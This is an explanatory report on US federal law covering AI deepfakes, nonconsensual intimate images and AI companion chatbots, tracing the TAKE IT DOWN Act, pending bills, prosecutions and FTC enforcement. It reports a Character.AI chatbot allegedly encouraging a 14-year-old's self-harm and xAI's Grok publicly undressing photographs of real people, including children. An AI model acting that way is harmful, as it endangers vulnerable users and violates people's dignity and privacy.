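# US federal law on deepfakes, AI-generated intimate images and AI companions

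## The harms, and what federal law offered before 2025

The US Congress has passed one law aimed at AI deepfakes, which are realistic images, videos or recordings, made or altered by AI, that show a person doing or saying something they did not. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent and requires websites and apps to remove them on request. Four related bills were pending in early December 2026. The DEFIANCE Act would let people sue over sexual deepfakes, and the NO FAKES Act would give everyone a right over copies of their voice and likeness. The other two bills deal with AI companions, which are chatbots designed to simulate friendship, romance or another emotional relationship with the user. The GUARD Act would keep AI companions away from minors, and the KIDS Act is a broader package on children's online safety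 that also covers chatbots.

### Three harms

In October 2023 a student at a high school in Aledo, Texas, took ordinary photographs of Elliston Berry, who was 14, and several of her friends, used an AI program to swap their clothes for naked bodies, and shared the results on Snapchat. Some of the pictures stayed up for about nine months, until the office of Senator Ted Cruz of Texas contacted the company. Each was a nonconsensual intimate image, meaning a real or fabricated nude or sexual image of an identifiable person that someone shares without that person's consent. The TAKE IT DOWN and DEFIANCE texts use the term "digital forgery" for a fabricated intimate image that looks authentic.

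Copying someone's voice can harm them commercially rather than sexually. In April 2023 an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song whose vocals AI software had made to sound like Drake and the Weeknd, neither of whom had sung on it. The two singers had lost control of their voices, which they earn a living from. The NO FAKES Act's term for such a copy is a "digital replica", meaning a realistic computer-generated version of a person's voice or visual likeness, sexual or not. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) also lists fraudulent advertisements, fake recordings of public figures and the exploitation of private individuals, including minors, as harms.

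The harm from AI companions arises in private conversations between a child and a product, and can involve no image or copy of anyone, so rules about publishing and removing material do little to address it. Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, a service that offers conversation with invented personalities, and grew attached to one of them. He died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. The campaign group Tech Oversight (2026) states that a chatbot had encouraged him to harm himself. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company over his death. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports on Juliana, a girl in Colorado who began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

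Congress took up sexual deepfakes first. In January 2024, fabricated explicit images of Taylor Swift spread on X. Kennedy Aikey writes in the *University of Cincinnati Law Review* that the images drew more than 47 million views before X suspended the account responsible, and that they probably came from a free Microsoft image generator. Senators introduced the first version of the DEFIANCE Act the same month. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024, using the Aledo case as a leading example.

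It is harder to determine how common the school cases are. Aikey cites a 2024 report from the Center for Democracy and Technology in which 15% of high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and a 2025 study by the child-safety group Thorn in which one in eight teenagers knew someone who had been targeted with deepfake nudes. Both figures measure awareness, and hundreds of students can hear about a single incident in a school of a thousand, so neither is a rate of victims. They do show that what happened in Aledo was not an isolated case.

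### Intimate images: state law, child protection law and the 2022 right to sue

By the early 2020s, an adult whose former partner posted a real nude photograph of them had a fair chance of some remedy under state law. The Congressional Research Service reported in *Federal Civil Action for Disclosure of Intimate Images* (2022) that nearly all 50 states had a law on the subject. Most made it a crime to share such an image if the person sharing it intended to harass, or had some level of knowledge that the subject had not agreed. Some states, including New York and Pennsylvania, also allowed civil suits. According to the National Association of Attorneys General article *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* (2025), every state had some protection by August 2025, but gaps remained.

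These laws restrict speech, so defendants challenged them under the First Amendment. The highest courts of Illinois, Indiana, Minnesota, Texas and Vermont all rejected the challenges. All but the Illinois court applied strict scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Laws that restrict speech for its content seldom pass this test. The Congressional Research Service explains that these statutes survived partly because they required some degree of fault about consent, and because several made exceptions for police work or matters of public concern, or applied only where the person could reasonably expect privacy. The privacy condition fits deepfakes poorly, since a fabricated picture does not expose a real private moment.

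Federal law had no crime specifically about intimate images of adults. For minors, the statutes on child sexual abuse material cover some fabrications, including a picture altered so that an identifiable minor appears to engage in "sexually explicit conduct". Aledo shows the limits of these statutes. The term covers a lascivious display of the genitals but not all nudity, so a fake of a girl simply standing undressed may fall outside it. The penalties, which include a five-year minimum prison term for an adult who distributes the material, also suit adult offenders better than classmates.

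In March 2022 Congress added a private right of action, which lets the injured person sue without waiting for a prosecutor or regulator. *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, 15 U.S.C. 6851, took effect that October. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant disclosed an intimate image of her without her consent, and either knew she had not consented or recklessly disregarded whether she had. Agreeing to have the picture taken, or sending it to someone herself, does not count as consent to its distribution. If she wins, she can recover her actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal fees, and the court can order the defendant to stop. A judge may also let her sue under a pseudonym. A guardian or another family member can sue on behalf of a child. The section excludes most commercial pornography, good-faith disclosures to police, courts or doctors, and matters of public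 concern.

The section's wording makes it doubtful that Elliston Berry could have used it. It defines a "depicted individual" as someone "whose body appears in whole or in part" in the image and whom a viewer can identify, and it defines the image itself by the exposed intimate parts "of an identifiable individual". A face-swapped nude puts the victim's face on a body that is a stranger's or was generated by software. Her lawyer could argue that a face is part of a body, but the defendant would reply that the exposed parts are not hers, and the text seems to favor the defendant. The section also clearly leaves out a person who makes a fake and keeps it, because it covers only disclosure. The DEFIANCE text that the U.S. Senate passed amends this same section to add digital forgeries by name, which suggests that its drafters did not trust the old wording to cover them.

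### Voices and likenesses: a matter for the states

Singers had to turn to the "right of publicity", usually understood as the right to stop others from making unauthorised commercial use of one's name, image, voice or other marks of identity. This right comes from state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence Prompts Renewed Consideration of a Federal Right of Publicity* (2024) found that federal laws did not protect it comprehensively. Federal trademark law is a partial substitute when a fake misleads buyers into thinking a celebrity has endorsed a product, but it is of little use to a private person or against a song openly labelled as AI.

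By August 2026, eight states had laws specifically on AI replicas of a voice or likeness, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026): Tennessee, California, Illinois, New York, Utah, Arkansas, Montana and Washington. These laws vary considerably in scope, so a song released nationwide may be treated differently from state to state.

Copyright offers limited protection against voice imitation. It protects a particular recording, but US law expressly allows a new recording that merely imitates the sounds of an old one. Universal Music Group, the company behind both singers imitated on "Heart on My Sleeve", therefore needed something in the track that it could claim as copied. It found a short sample of a producer's spoken tag, and YouTube took the song down over that. An imitator could avoid such a claim by leaving out the tag.

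### Platforms: Section 230 and the copyright exception

Suing the person who posted an image often achieves little because that person may be anonymous, abroad or penniless. The platform is easy to find and has money, but Section 230, a 1996 federal provision, shields online services from most liability for what their users post. If a man uploads his former girlfriend's photograph to a forum and she sues them both under the 2022 law, her claim against him can proceed, but the forum can usually get the claim against it dismissed before anyone examines the facts, because another person supplied the content.

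The 2022 law is silent on how it fits with Section 230. A court could decide that the newer and more specific statute overrides the shield, but the Congressional Research Service thought this less likely than a reading that keeps both in force. The victim would then have to show that the platform itself created or helped develop the content. In some courts that means a direct and material contribution to what made it unlawful. In 2021 and 2022 a few federal judges did let claims proceed against pornography sites that had allegedly curated playlists of illegal videos. An ordinary social network that merely hosts a user's upload is much safer. (A chatbot company is in a different position again, since its own system writes the replies; whether Section 230 covers them is contested.)

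Two exceptions to Section 230's liability shield matter for the laws Congress has tried to pass since. The shield does not block federal criminal law, so a new federal crime can in principle apply to a platform as well as to a user. It also does not block intellectual property claims, though courts disagree about whether that exception covers state rights of publicity. The federal appeals court for California and its neighbours has limited the exception to federal intellectual property, while the one covering Pennsylvania has allowed a state publicity claim to proceed. The NO FAKES Act would avoid this dispute because, as Holland & Knight describes it, the bill would create a new federal intellectual property right.

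Congress had already set up a notice-and-removal system for copyright in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. A copyright owner sends the platform a notice that identifies the work and the offending copy, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. If the platform removes the copy promptly and meets some other conditions, it doesn't owe damages for hosting it. The person who posted the material can send a counter-notice asking for its return. The platform then has to restore it after 10 to 14 business days, unless the copyright owner has gone to court by then. Someone who knowingly lies in either document can owe the other side damages.

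This process is called notice and takedown. Later bills borrow from it because it doesn't require a judge, which is also the main complaint against it. A platform risks a lawsuit by leaving material up but risks little by removing it, so a cautious company will take down lawful material when in doubt. The counter-notice is meant to correct this.

Victims of intimate-image abuse have used copyright claims themselves. Whoever takes a photograph normally owns the copyright in it, and by some estimates a large share of these images are selfies. Copyright does not help a victim whose partner took the photograph, and it works badly at best against fakes.

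### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, could act on these harms without a new statute by using its power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, as when a company advertises a chatbot as safe for children while knowing it is not. To call a practice unfair, the FTC must show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Both tests are flexible enough to cover AI companions. But the power applies only to businesses, not to a schoolboy using an app, and the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first offence under these standards. A specific statute can allow such fines. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the FTC enforces a duty to remove intimate images within 48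 hours of notice, and Congress gave a breach the same status as a breach of an FTC rule, so the FTC can seek fines for a first offence.

The FTC can also study an industry without accusing anyone. A 6(b) order, named after a section of the agency's founding statute, compels a company to answer written questions about its business and practices. The FTC usually publishes a report on what it learns, but it can also use the information to open a case.

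### How a bill moves, and when it dies

A bill normally goes first to a committee, whose members can hold hearings, amend the text and vote to send it on. The full Senate does not have to act on a bill that a committee has approved, and many bills stop in committee or soon after. The Senate Judiciary Committee voted unanimously to advance the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by the senator's office. The same committee advanced the NO FAKES Act on 18 June, as Roll Call reported in *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

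In the Senate, a contested bill needs days of debate and usually 60 of 100 votes to end that debate. A bill can avoid this by unanimous consent, in which a senator asks for it to pass and, if nobody objects, it passes without a recorded vote. The Senate passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act this way, and did the same with the DEFIANCE Act on 13 January 2026. A single objection blocks this route. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee tried to pass the NO FAKES Act on 30 September 2026, but Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, objected, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which draws on Politico's reporting.

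The House has its own faster procedure, "suspension of the rules", which limits debate and bars floor amendments but requires two-thirds of those voting. The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed this way by 409 votes to 2. The KIDS Act passed much more narrowly on 29 June 2026, by 267 to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). That was 11 more votes than the 256 it needed.

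Both chambers then have to pass the same text before it goes to the president, and the KIDS Act is in trouble at this stage. On 5 August a Senate committee unanimously approved a rival bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, along with three other child-safety proposals. Hagen (2026), in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, notes that this leaves the two chambers with differences to settle. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called the House package "toothless".

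The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce it, but it must go through the whole process again. The DEFIANCE Act passed the Senate in July 2024 and lapsed when the House did not vote on it. On 2 December 2026 it was again waiting for a House vote. According to *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a Semblen page that tracks where members stand, the bill was at the House desk and could go to a vote without passing through a committee. *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, by the campaign group Fight for the Future, says the decision rests with Speaker Mike Johnson, who controls what reaches the House floor.

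| Measure | Task it serves | Status, with date |
|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Having an intimate image removed and its publisher prosecuted | Law since 19 May 2025; platforms' removal duty in force since 19 May 2026 |
| DEFIANCE Act | Suing over a sexual deepfake | Passed the Senate 13 January 2026; no House vote as of 2 December 2026 |
| NO FAKES Act | Suing over a copied voice or likeness | Cleared a Senate committee 18 June 2026; blocked on the Senate floor 30 September 2026 |
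| GUARD Act | Keeping AI companions away from minors | Cleared a Senate committee 30 April 2026 |
| KIDS Act | Protecting minors online, including from chatbots | Passed the House 29 June 2026; a Senate committee approved a rival bill 5 August 2026 |

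## Getting an intimate image removed and its publisher prosecuted: the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The criminal provisions of the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) took effect as soon as President Trump signed it, but platforms had a year to set up the removal procedure.

The bill passed easily by the standards of internet regulation. Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey held it up briefly because he thought some of its language was vague and its criminal penalties potentially too broad. He gave way under public pressure, as Beck recounts in *Fake Images and Real Victims*, a Court Watch newsletter article reviewing the first prosecutions. The Senate passed the final text on 13 February 2025 and the House on 28 April. First Lady Melania Trump had campaigned for the bill.

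### What prosecutors must prove

The offence is to "knowingly publish" an intimate image of an identifiable person through an online service. The Act takes its definition of an intimate image from the 2022 law on civil suits, which requires the image to show sexual fluids, a sex act, or uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or post-pubescent female nipple. A picture of a woman in a bikini does not normally qualify, even if the person who shared it wanted to humiliate her.

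Suppose a man posts a nude selfie that his former girlfriend once sent him. Prosecutors would have to prove that he knew, or should have known, that she could reasonably expect privacy. They would also have to prove that she had not voluntarily exposed what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting, that it is not a matter of public concern, and that publishing it was meant to harm her or did. Harm includes damage to her mental health, finances or reputation, and if the post caused any of these, it is no defense that he meant it as a joke. As under the 2022 law, it does not help him that she sent him the picture herself.

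For digital forgeries of adults, Congress replaced the privacy condition with a simpler one, that the person shown did not consent to publication, and kept the other conditions. The forgery must also be convincing enough that a reasonable person looking at it as a whole could not tell it from an authentic picture, which leaves out cartoons and clumsy collages. Beck reports that a victim in the first case under the Act noticed that the images looked glossy and that the body was unlike hers. A stranger might not have noticed, but no jury had to consider the point because the defendant pleaded guilty. It is also unclear how the test applies to a picture that would fool a reasonable person if it didn't have a caption saying that AI made it.

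When the person shown is a minor, prosecutors have to prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. They do not have to prove harm or a lack of consent. The Act leaves images that already count as child sexual abuse material to older statutes with heavier penalties, so its provisions on minors mostly cover pictures that those statutes may miss, like the Aledo fakes.

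The Act makes exceptions for police and intelligence work, and for good-faith disclosures to the police, in court proceedings, or for medical, scientific or educational purposes. A woman who receives an unwanted nude photograph can show it to someone while seeking help. People can also publish intimate images of themselves.

| Offence | Maximum prison term, adult victim | Maximum prison term, minor victim |
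|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real image or a digital forgery | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a digital forgery | 18 months | 30 months |

Threatening to publish an image is a crime if the person does it to intimidate, coerce or extort, or to cause mental distress. After a conviction for publishing, the court must also order the offender to compensate the victim and forfeit any proceeds and any equipment used.

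Making an image is not an offence under the Act. A man who generates fake nudes of a colleague and keeps them on his laptop has not broken this law, and neither has the company whose software he used. He breaks it when he publishes one or threatens to. The DEFIANCE bill would let the colleague sue him. Congress did not define "publish". Posting a picture on a public page clearly counts, but a defendant who texted it to one person could argue that he had not published it.

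### How a removal request works

A covered platform is a website, app or online service that serves the public and either mainly hosts what its users post or regularly publishes nonconsensual intimate images. The FTC's guidance for businesses mentions social media, messaging, image and video sharing, and gaming. Congress exempted broadband providers, email, and sites that mostly offer material they select themselves, such as a film-streaming service with a comment section. A site that makes a business of nonconsensual images cannot use that last exemption. Nonprofit platforms must comply too, although the FTC normally has no authority over them. According to IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, the test appears to apply to each service rather than to the whole company. A retailer that runs a customer photo forum might therefore have duties for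 the forum.

Suppose a woman finds a fake nude of herself on an image-sharing site where she has no account. The site must display a clear, plain-language notice explaining how to request removal. Her request needs her contact details, a physical or electronic signature, and enough information for the site to find the picture, such as a link. It must also briefly state that she believes in good faith that she did not consent to publication. She does not have to swear to this or send identification. If she submits the form at 9.30 a.m. on a Monday, the site's 48 hours to remove the picture begin when it receives the form. If she had left out the link, the site could have said that the request was invalid and the 48 hours had not begun.

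The FTC advises platforms to give each request a tracking number and to make the process easy for people without accounts. While she waits, she can also use StopNCII, a free service that turns an image into a digital fingerprint, or "hash", and sends only the hash to participating platforms. According to the FTC's advice for victims, those platforms can then block matching uploads. This may help with copies on sites she has not found. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs a similar service for images of minors, which is also called Take It Down.

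On Monday afternoon a moderator opens the request. The site has to act "as soon as possible", and within 48 hours at most. It must remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies", whether or not she has reported them. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, describes the extent of this search as uncertain. A cropped version may not be identical, and a second fake made from the same photograph isn't. The FTC only asks platforms to "consider" using hashes to stop a removed picture from being uploaded again, so she may have to file another request if someone reposts it.

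If the picture is still up at 9.30 on Wednesday, she can report the site through the FTC's complaint portal. According to the FTC's video guide, she names the platform, says where the picture is and describes how she tried to get it removed. One report can include up to five images on the same platform, and she decides how much to say about herself. Someone else can file for her with her permission. She should make a separate report to the local police and the FBI about the person who posted the picture.

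The FTC tells consumers that only platforms can take a picture down, not the agency itself. It can investigate the site and seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, as of May 2026. The FTC Act counts each day of a continuing failure as a separate violation, so a week's inaction over one picture could in theory cost the site $371,616. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives the woman no right to sue the site, and Section 230 still blocks most other claims she might bring, so the picture may stay up if the FTC does nothing.

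### Prosecutions and FTC action so far

James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under the Act when he pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* describes harassing messages to at least six women, with both real and AI-generated nudes. He sent one victim's co-workers a fabricated video of her having sex with her father, and he posted AI-generated abuse images of local boys. His phone held more than 24 AI platforms and gave him access to over 100 web-based models. Beck adds that he had posed as a sympathetic friend to one of the women while tormenting her anonymously. After he admitted to local police that he had sent the messages, he was put under a protection order. Within about three months, her co-workers were getting the images.

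404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reported that Strahler received a 15-year sentence on 8 September 2026. The Act can account for very little of that, because his conviction under it, for publishing forgeries of adults, carried at most two years. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. He began the harassment in December 2024 and his federal arrest came in June 2025, so the Act was in force only for the last few weeks of the harassment.

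Two cases in Brooklyn are a better test of the Act because they rest on it alone. On 20 May 2026, in *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against Cornelius Shannon, 51, and Arturo Hernandez, 20. Prosecutors allege that Shannon published at least 360 albums of deepfakes showing about 90 women, and that people viewed them millions of times. They accuse Hernandez of publishing about 113 albums showing about 50 women, not all of them public figures. According to Beck, one album was made from graduation pictures in a high-school yearbook. Each man faces up to two years in prison if convicted.

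The government has also used the Act against websites. In June 2026 it seized the domains of CFAKE and SOCFAKE, which had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Italian police had alerted US authorities, and French police arrested a man in Nice. To issue the seizure warrant, a judge had to find only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial.

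These cases involve prolific offenders with many victims. Beck doubts that the Act will do as much about the former boyfriend or classmate who makes a few pictures of one person, and such cases are less likely to come to the FBI's attention. Experts quoted in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) also warn that prosecutions are getting harder. Prosecutors can use older laws when there is a wider pattern of harassment, as they did when they charged a New York man with cyberstalking over AI-generated nudes (U.S. Department of Justice, *New York man faces federal cyberstalking charge after posting AI-generated nude images*).

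In the week before the removal duty took effect, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson sent warning letters to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, Snapchat, Discord and X. The FTC opened its complaint portal on 19 May (FTC, 2026). The next day it sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" websites, whose tools turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude.

The FTC alleged in those letters that the sites broke the law by having no removal process. In its template, the FTC (2026) gave each company 48 hours to get in touch about a plan to comply and noted that the letter was not a formal finding. A nudify site could meet this demand by adding a removal form and answering requests on time, while still selling fake nudes.

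No FTC lawsuit under the Act was publicly known by early December 2026. The nearest case was against Digital Forensics, a company selling help to victims of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to release intimate images unless the victim pays. The FTC (2026) announced on 12 October that a court had temporarily halted the company's activities. But the FTC alleged that Digital Forensics had misled customers into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks, which is ordinary consumer deception that the agency could have pursued without the Act.

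### The Grok images

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs of real people, including children, to put them in bikinis or otherwise undress them, and would do so publicly. Masnick (2026) recounts in the Techdirt post *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* that Musk joined in by asking for a bikini picture of himself and called the result "perfect". After the press reported on the images of children, Musk said that people who used Grok this way would "suffer consequences".

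The Act was poorly suited to this episode. Most bikini pictures fell outside it because they exposed none of the body parts in its definition. A realistic nude could qualify, and the criminal provisions were already in force, so prosecutors could in principle have charged a user who had Grok publish one. Even then, who published it was debatable, since the user typed the request but Grok's account posted the picture. To convict xAI, prosecutors would have had to prove that the company knowingly published the image, which is difficult when software produces and posts it automatically.

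Victims could not use the removal procedure either, because X had no duty to operate one until 19 May. They can now demand that X remove a nude image of them within 48 hours. But another user can then ask Grok for a new one, which the earlier demand does not cover because it is not an identical copy. The Act does not require xAI to make Grok refuse such requests.

Pressure on the tools has therefore come from elsewhere. Masnick reports that police have arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after reports from X, and that victims are suing xAI. xAI has also sued a user. Beck reports that in July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 nudify apps from their stores.

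Minnesota passed a ban on nudification technology itself, and by late July 2026 xAI had sued to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns such tools but considers the ban so overbroad that xAI's challenge is a good one.

### Objections to the removal procedure

Most criticism of the Act is about its removal provisions. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which works with victims and had long wanted publishing intimate images without consent to be a federal crime, welcomed the criminal provisions but warned that people could easily misuse the removal provisions.

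The duty to remove is wider than the crime. Publishing a news photograph of a woman who protested topless in a city square is not a crime, because she exposed herself voluntarily in public and the protest is probably a matter of public concern. The removal section has neither exception. It covers any intimate image published without the consent of the person shown, so she could demand that a social network remove the photograph, and the photographer would have no procedure for getting it restored. Copyright law provides a counter-notice and damages for deliberate lies, but Congress left both out of this Act. A stranger could pretend to represent an adult performer, have her lawful videos removed and face no penalty under the Act.

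Supporters can reply that a counter-notice would help abusers. A man who had posted his former partner's picture could claim that she had agreed to it, and she would then have to go to court to keep it down. Speed also matters, because people can save and repost an image for as long as it stays online. The survivors' organisation RAINN, in *One Year After the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), welcomed the FTC portal as a direct way to hold platforms accountable. These are good reasons to remove an image before investigating the request. They do not explain why there is no penalty for deliberately false requests, since honest victims would have no reason to fear one.

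As under copyright law, platforms also have an incentive to remove too much. The Act generally protects them from lawsuits over good-faith removals if the circumstances make unlawful publication "apparent", and even without that protection they can usually remove whatever they like under their own terms of service. A small site with no lawyer therefore has little reason to spend two days investigating a doubtful request. The Act also does not require platforms to report how many requests they receive or reject, which makes it hard to find out how much lawful material they remove.

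On a messaging service with end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipients can read a message, so the company cannot look for copies of a reported picture. Congress exempted email but not encrypted messaging, and digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation fear that companies will weaken encryption or scan users' phones to comply. Companies have some defence, because the Act requires only "reasonable efforts" to remove "known" copies, and they can argue that a private message is not "published" on the platform at all. The FTC's guidance lists messaging services among those covered but does not specify what an encrypted one should do.

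Critics also worry that the government will enforce the Act selectively. In a speech to Congress in March 2025, Trump said he would use the bill for himself because nobody was treated worse online. Later that month he fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. An agency under the president's influence could threaten platforms that host his critics and go easy on those run by his allies. The FTC sent its reminder to X as well as to X's competitors, but a reminder carries no penalty. There is little evidence of whether the agency will enforce the Act evenly until it starts choosing whom to sue.

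No constitutional challenge to the removal procedure was known by early December 2026. Platforms have little incentive to bring one, since removing an image costs them less than a lawsuit, and the people whose posts they remove may never learn that the Act was the reason. A criminal defendant could more easily challenge the publishing offence. State courts upheld similar laws partly on privacy grounds that apply poorly to fakes, so prosecutors may need to rely more on the harm that a fake causes. If a court struck down the removal procedure, the criminal provisions would survive, because the Act provides that its remaining parts stay in force.

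## Suing over a sexual deepfake or a copied voice: the DEFIANCE and NO FAKES bills

Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a victim can get compensation only after prosecutors convict someone. The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, which the U.S. Senate passed in January 2026, would let victims sue without prosecutors by extending the 2022 right to sue over real intimate images to fabricated ones.

### Whom a victim could sue under the DEFIANCE Act

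The bill covers a nude or sexual image or video of an identifiable person that someone made or altered with software and that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. It applies even if a caption says the image is fake, which settles a question the TAKE IT DOWN Act leaves open. The bill keeps the 2022 law's awkward reference to a person "whose body appears in whole or in part", but its findings give a face pasted onto someone else's naked body as an example of a forgery. A court would therefore very probably let a victim like Elliston Berry sue.

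Suppose Mark uses an app to make a realistic sex video of his colleague Anna and posts it in a group chat. Tom, who isn't in the chat, asks Mark for the file and gets it. Paul sees the video in the chat and ignores it. Anna could sue Mark for making and sharing the video, and Tom for soliciting and receiving it. She could not sue Paul, who never asked for it, unless he kept a copy to pass it on. She would have to prove that Mark and Tom each knew she had not consented, or recklessly disregarded whether she had. Unlike prosecutors under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, she would not have to prove that anyone meant to harm her or that the video harmed her.

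Anna's case would be harder to prove if Mark had made the video and kept it to himself. She would then also have to show that he knew, or recklessly disregarded, that making it had harmed her or was reasonably likely to. That may be difficult if nobody else has seen the video. The bill's findings give her little support, because they describe victims as harmed when someone shares or obtains a forgery, or makes one in order to share it.

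Anna would have ten years to sue after discovering the video. For a child, the ten years would not start before her 18th birthday, so a girl who learned of a fake at 14 could sue until she was 28. Judges can already let plaintiffs use a pseudonym, and under the bill they could also seal documents that identify Anna and order that the video stay in the court's custody.

### What Anna could recover

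Anna could choose to recover either her actual losses or a fixed sum. The fixed sum would be $150,000, or $250,000 if what Mark did was connected with or directly caused sexual assault, stalking or harassment. If she lost her job and $60,000 in pay because of the video, she would get more by taking the fixed sum.

Her actual losses could be worth more if Mark had sold the video, because they include his profits. She would have to prove only his revenue, and he would have to prove his costs. If he took in $400,000 and proved $90,000 in costs, she could claim his $310,000 profit and her $60,000 in lost pay, for a total of $370,000. The court could also award punitive damages and her legal fees, and order Mark to delete the video. It is less clear whether she could collect $150,000 each from Mark and Tom, or a separate sum for each of several videos, because the bill does not specify how to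 count defendants or videos.

Either way, she can collect only what the defendants have. If whoever posted the video is anonymous, she would have to identify him through the ordinary court process, because the bill adds no quicker one.

The bill creates no new duties for platforms and does not mention Section 230. In 2024 Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming called an earlier version too broad, warning that platforms making good-faith efforts to remove deepfakes could face many lawsuits. Semblen reports both her criticism and praise from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy group, for pursuing the people who make and spread the images rather than the platforms. The foundation's reading is better, because a site that merely hosts Mark's upload could still use Section 230 to have Anna's claim dismissed. A company whose own chatbot generated the video would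 be less protected, but Anna would have to prove that the company produced it "knowingly".

Few groups object to the bill on free-speech grounds. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which often criticises internet regulation, endorsed the 2024 version because it would have little effect on valuable speech. Fight for the Future argues that the current bill is specific enough to avoid censorship. The 2022 law's exceptions, including the one for matters of public concern, would also apply to forgeries.

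### Why the House has not voted

Senator Lummis blocked the DEFIANCE bill on the Senate floor in June 2024 (Axios, 2024). The Senate took it out of committee and passed it on 23 July (GovInfo, 2024), but the House let it lapse.

The House now has two versions of the DEFIANCE Act. The Senate's bill, S. 1837, arrived on 13 January 2026 and has been "held at the desk" since, according to the timeline in The Lobby News' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*. FastDemocracy's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (2025) lists the House's version, H.R. 3562, as going to the House Judiciary Committee on 21 May 2025. If the House passed S. 1837 unchanged, the bill would go straight to the president. H.R. 3562 would still need the Senate's approval after passing the House, which makes it a poor choice with so little time left.

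Representatives Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, and Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, lead the House effort. In July 2026 Politico reported that Republican leaders were holding the bill back to deny Ocasio-Cortez a victory before a possible 2028 presidential run. Its sources were four unnamed people working closely on the legislation, according to Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026). Their account is not conclusive, because they have a reason to embarrass the leaders blocking their bill.

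The statements on the record are consistent with it, though. Lee told Politico that she had "growing concern" about the delay and that giving Ocasio-Cortez a win should not prevent a vote. Jim Jordan, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, called the bill very important but offered no timetable. Speaker Mike Johnson said he supported it but was unsure of its status in committee, according to Wheeler's article in the conservative Daily Wire, *Republicans Love This AOC-Led Bill, But They Don't Want To Pass It*. Johnson can bring up the Senate's bill directly, without the committee. None of the three objected to what the bill would do.

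At a press conference with Paris Hilton on 22 January, Ocasio-Cortez and Lee had asked Johnson for a vote, according to *Ocasio-Cortez, Lee Join House Members and Advocates in Calling to Pass DEFIANCE* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). Hilton was 19 when a former boyfriend leaked an explicit video of her, and she says that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her are online. Yilek (2026) reported for CBS News that she returned to the Capitol on 17 November to ask again. A photograph by Williams (2026) in *Capitol Lens* shows her there with Ocasio-Cortez. The House had still not voted on 2 December.

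### The NO FAKES Act: a right in one's own voice and face

The NO FAKES Act covers fakes of any kind, sexual or not. Its sponsors published a draft in 2023 and introduced bills in 2024, 2025 and May 2026 (Manatt, *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, 2026). The latest Senate bill, S. 4591, has eight Republican and eight Democratic sponsors (U.S. Senate, *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2026*, 2026). The coalition behind it includes Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms (S&P Global, 2026). The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June, and six days later it went onto the calendar for consideration by the full Senate (BillTrack50, 2026).

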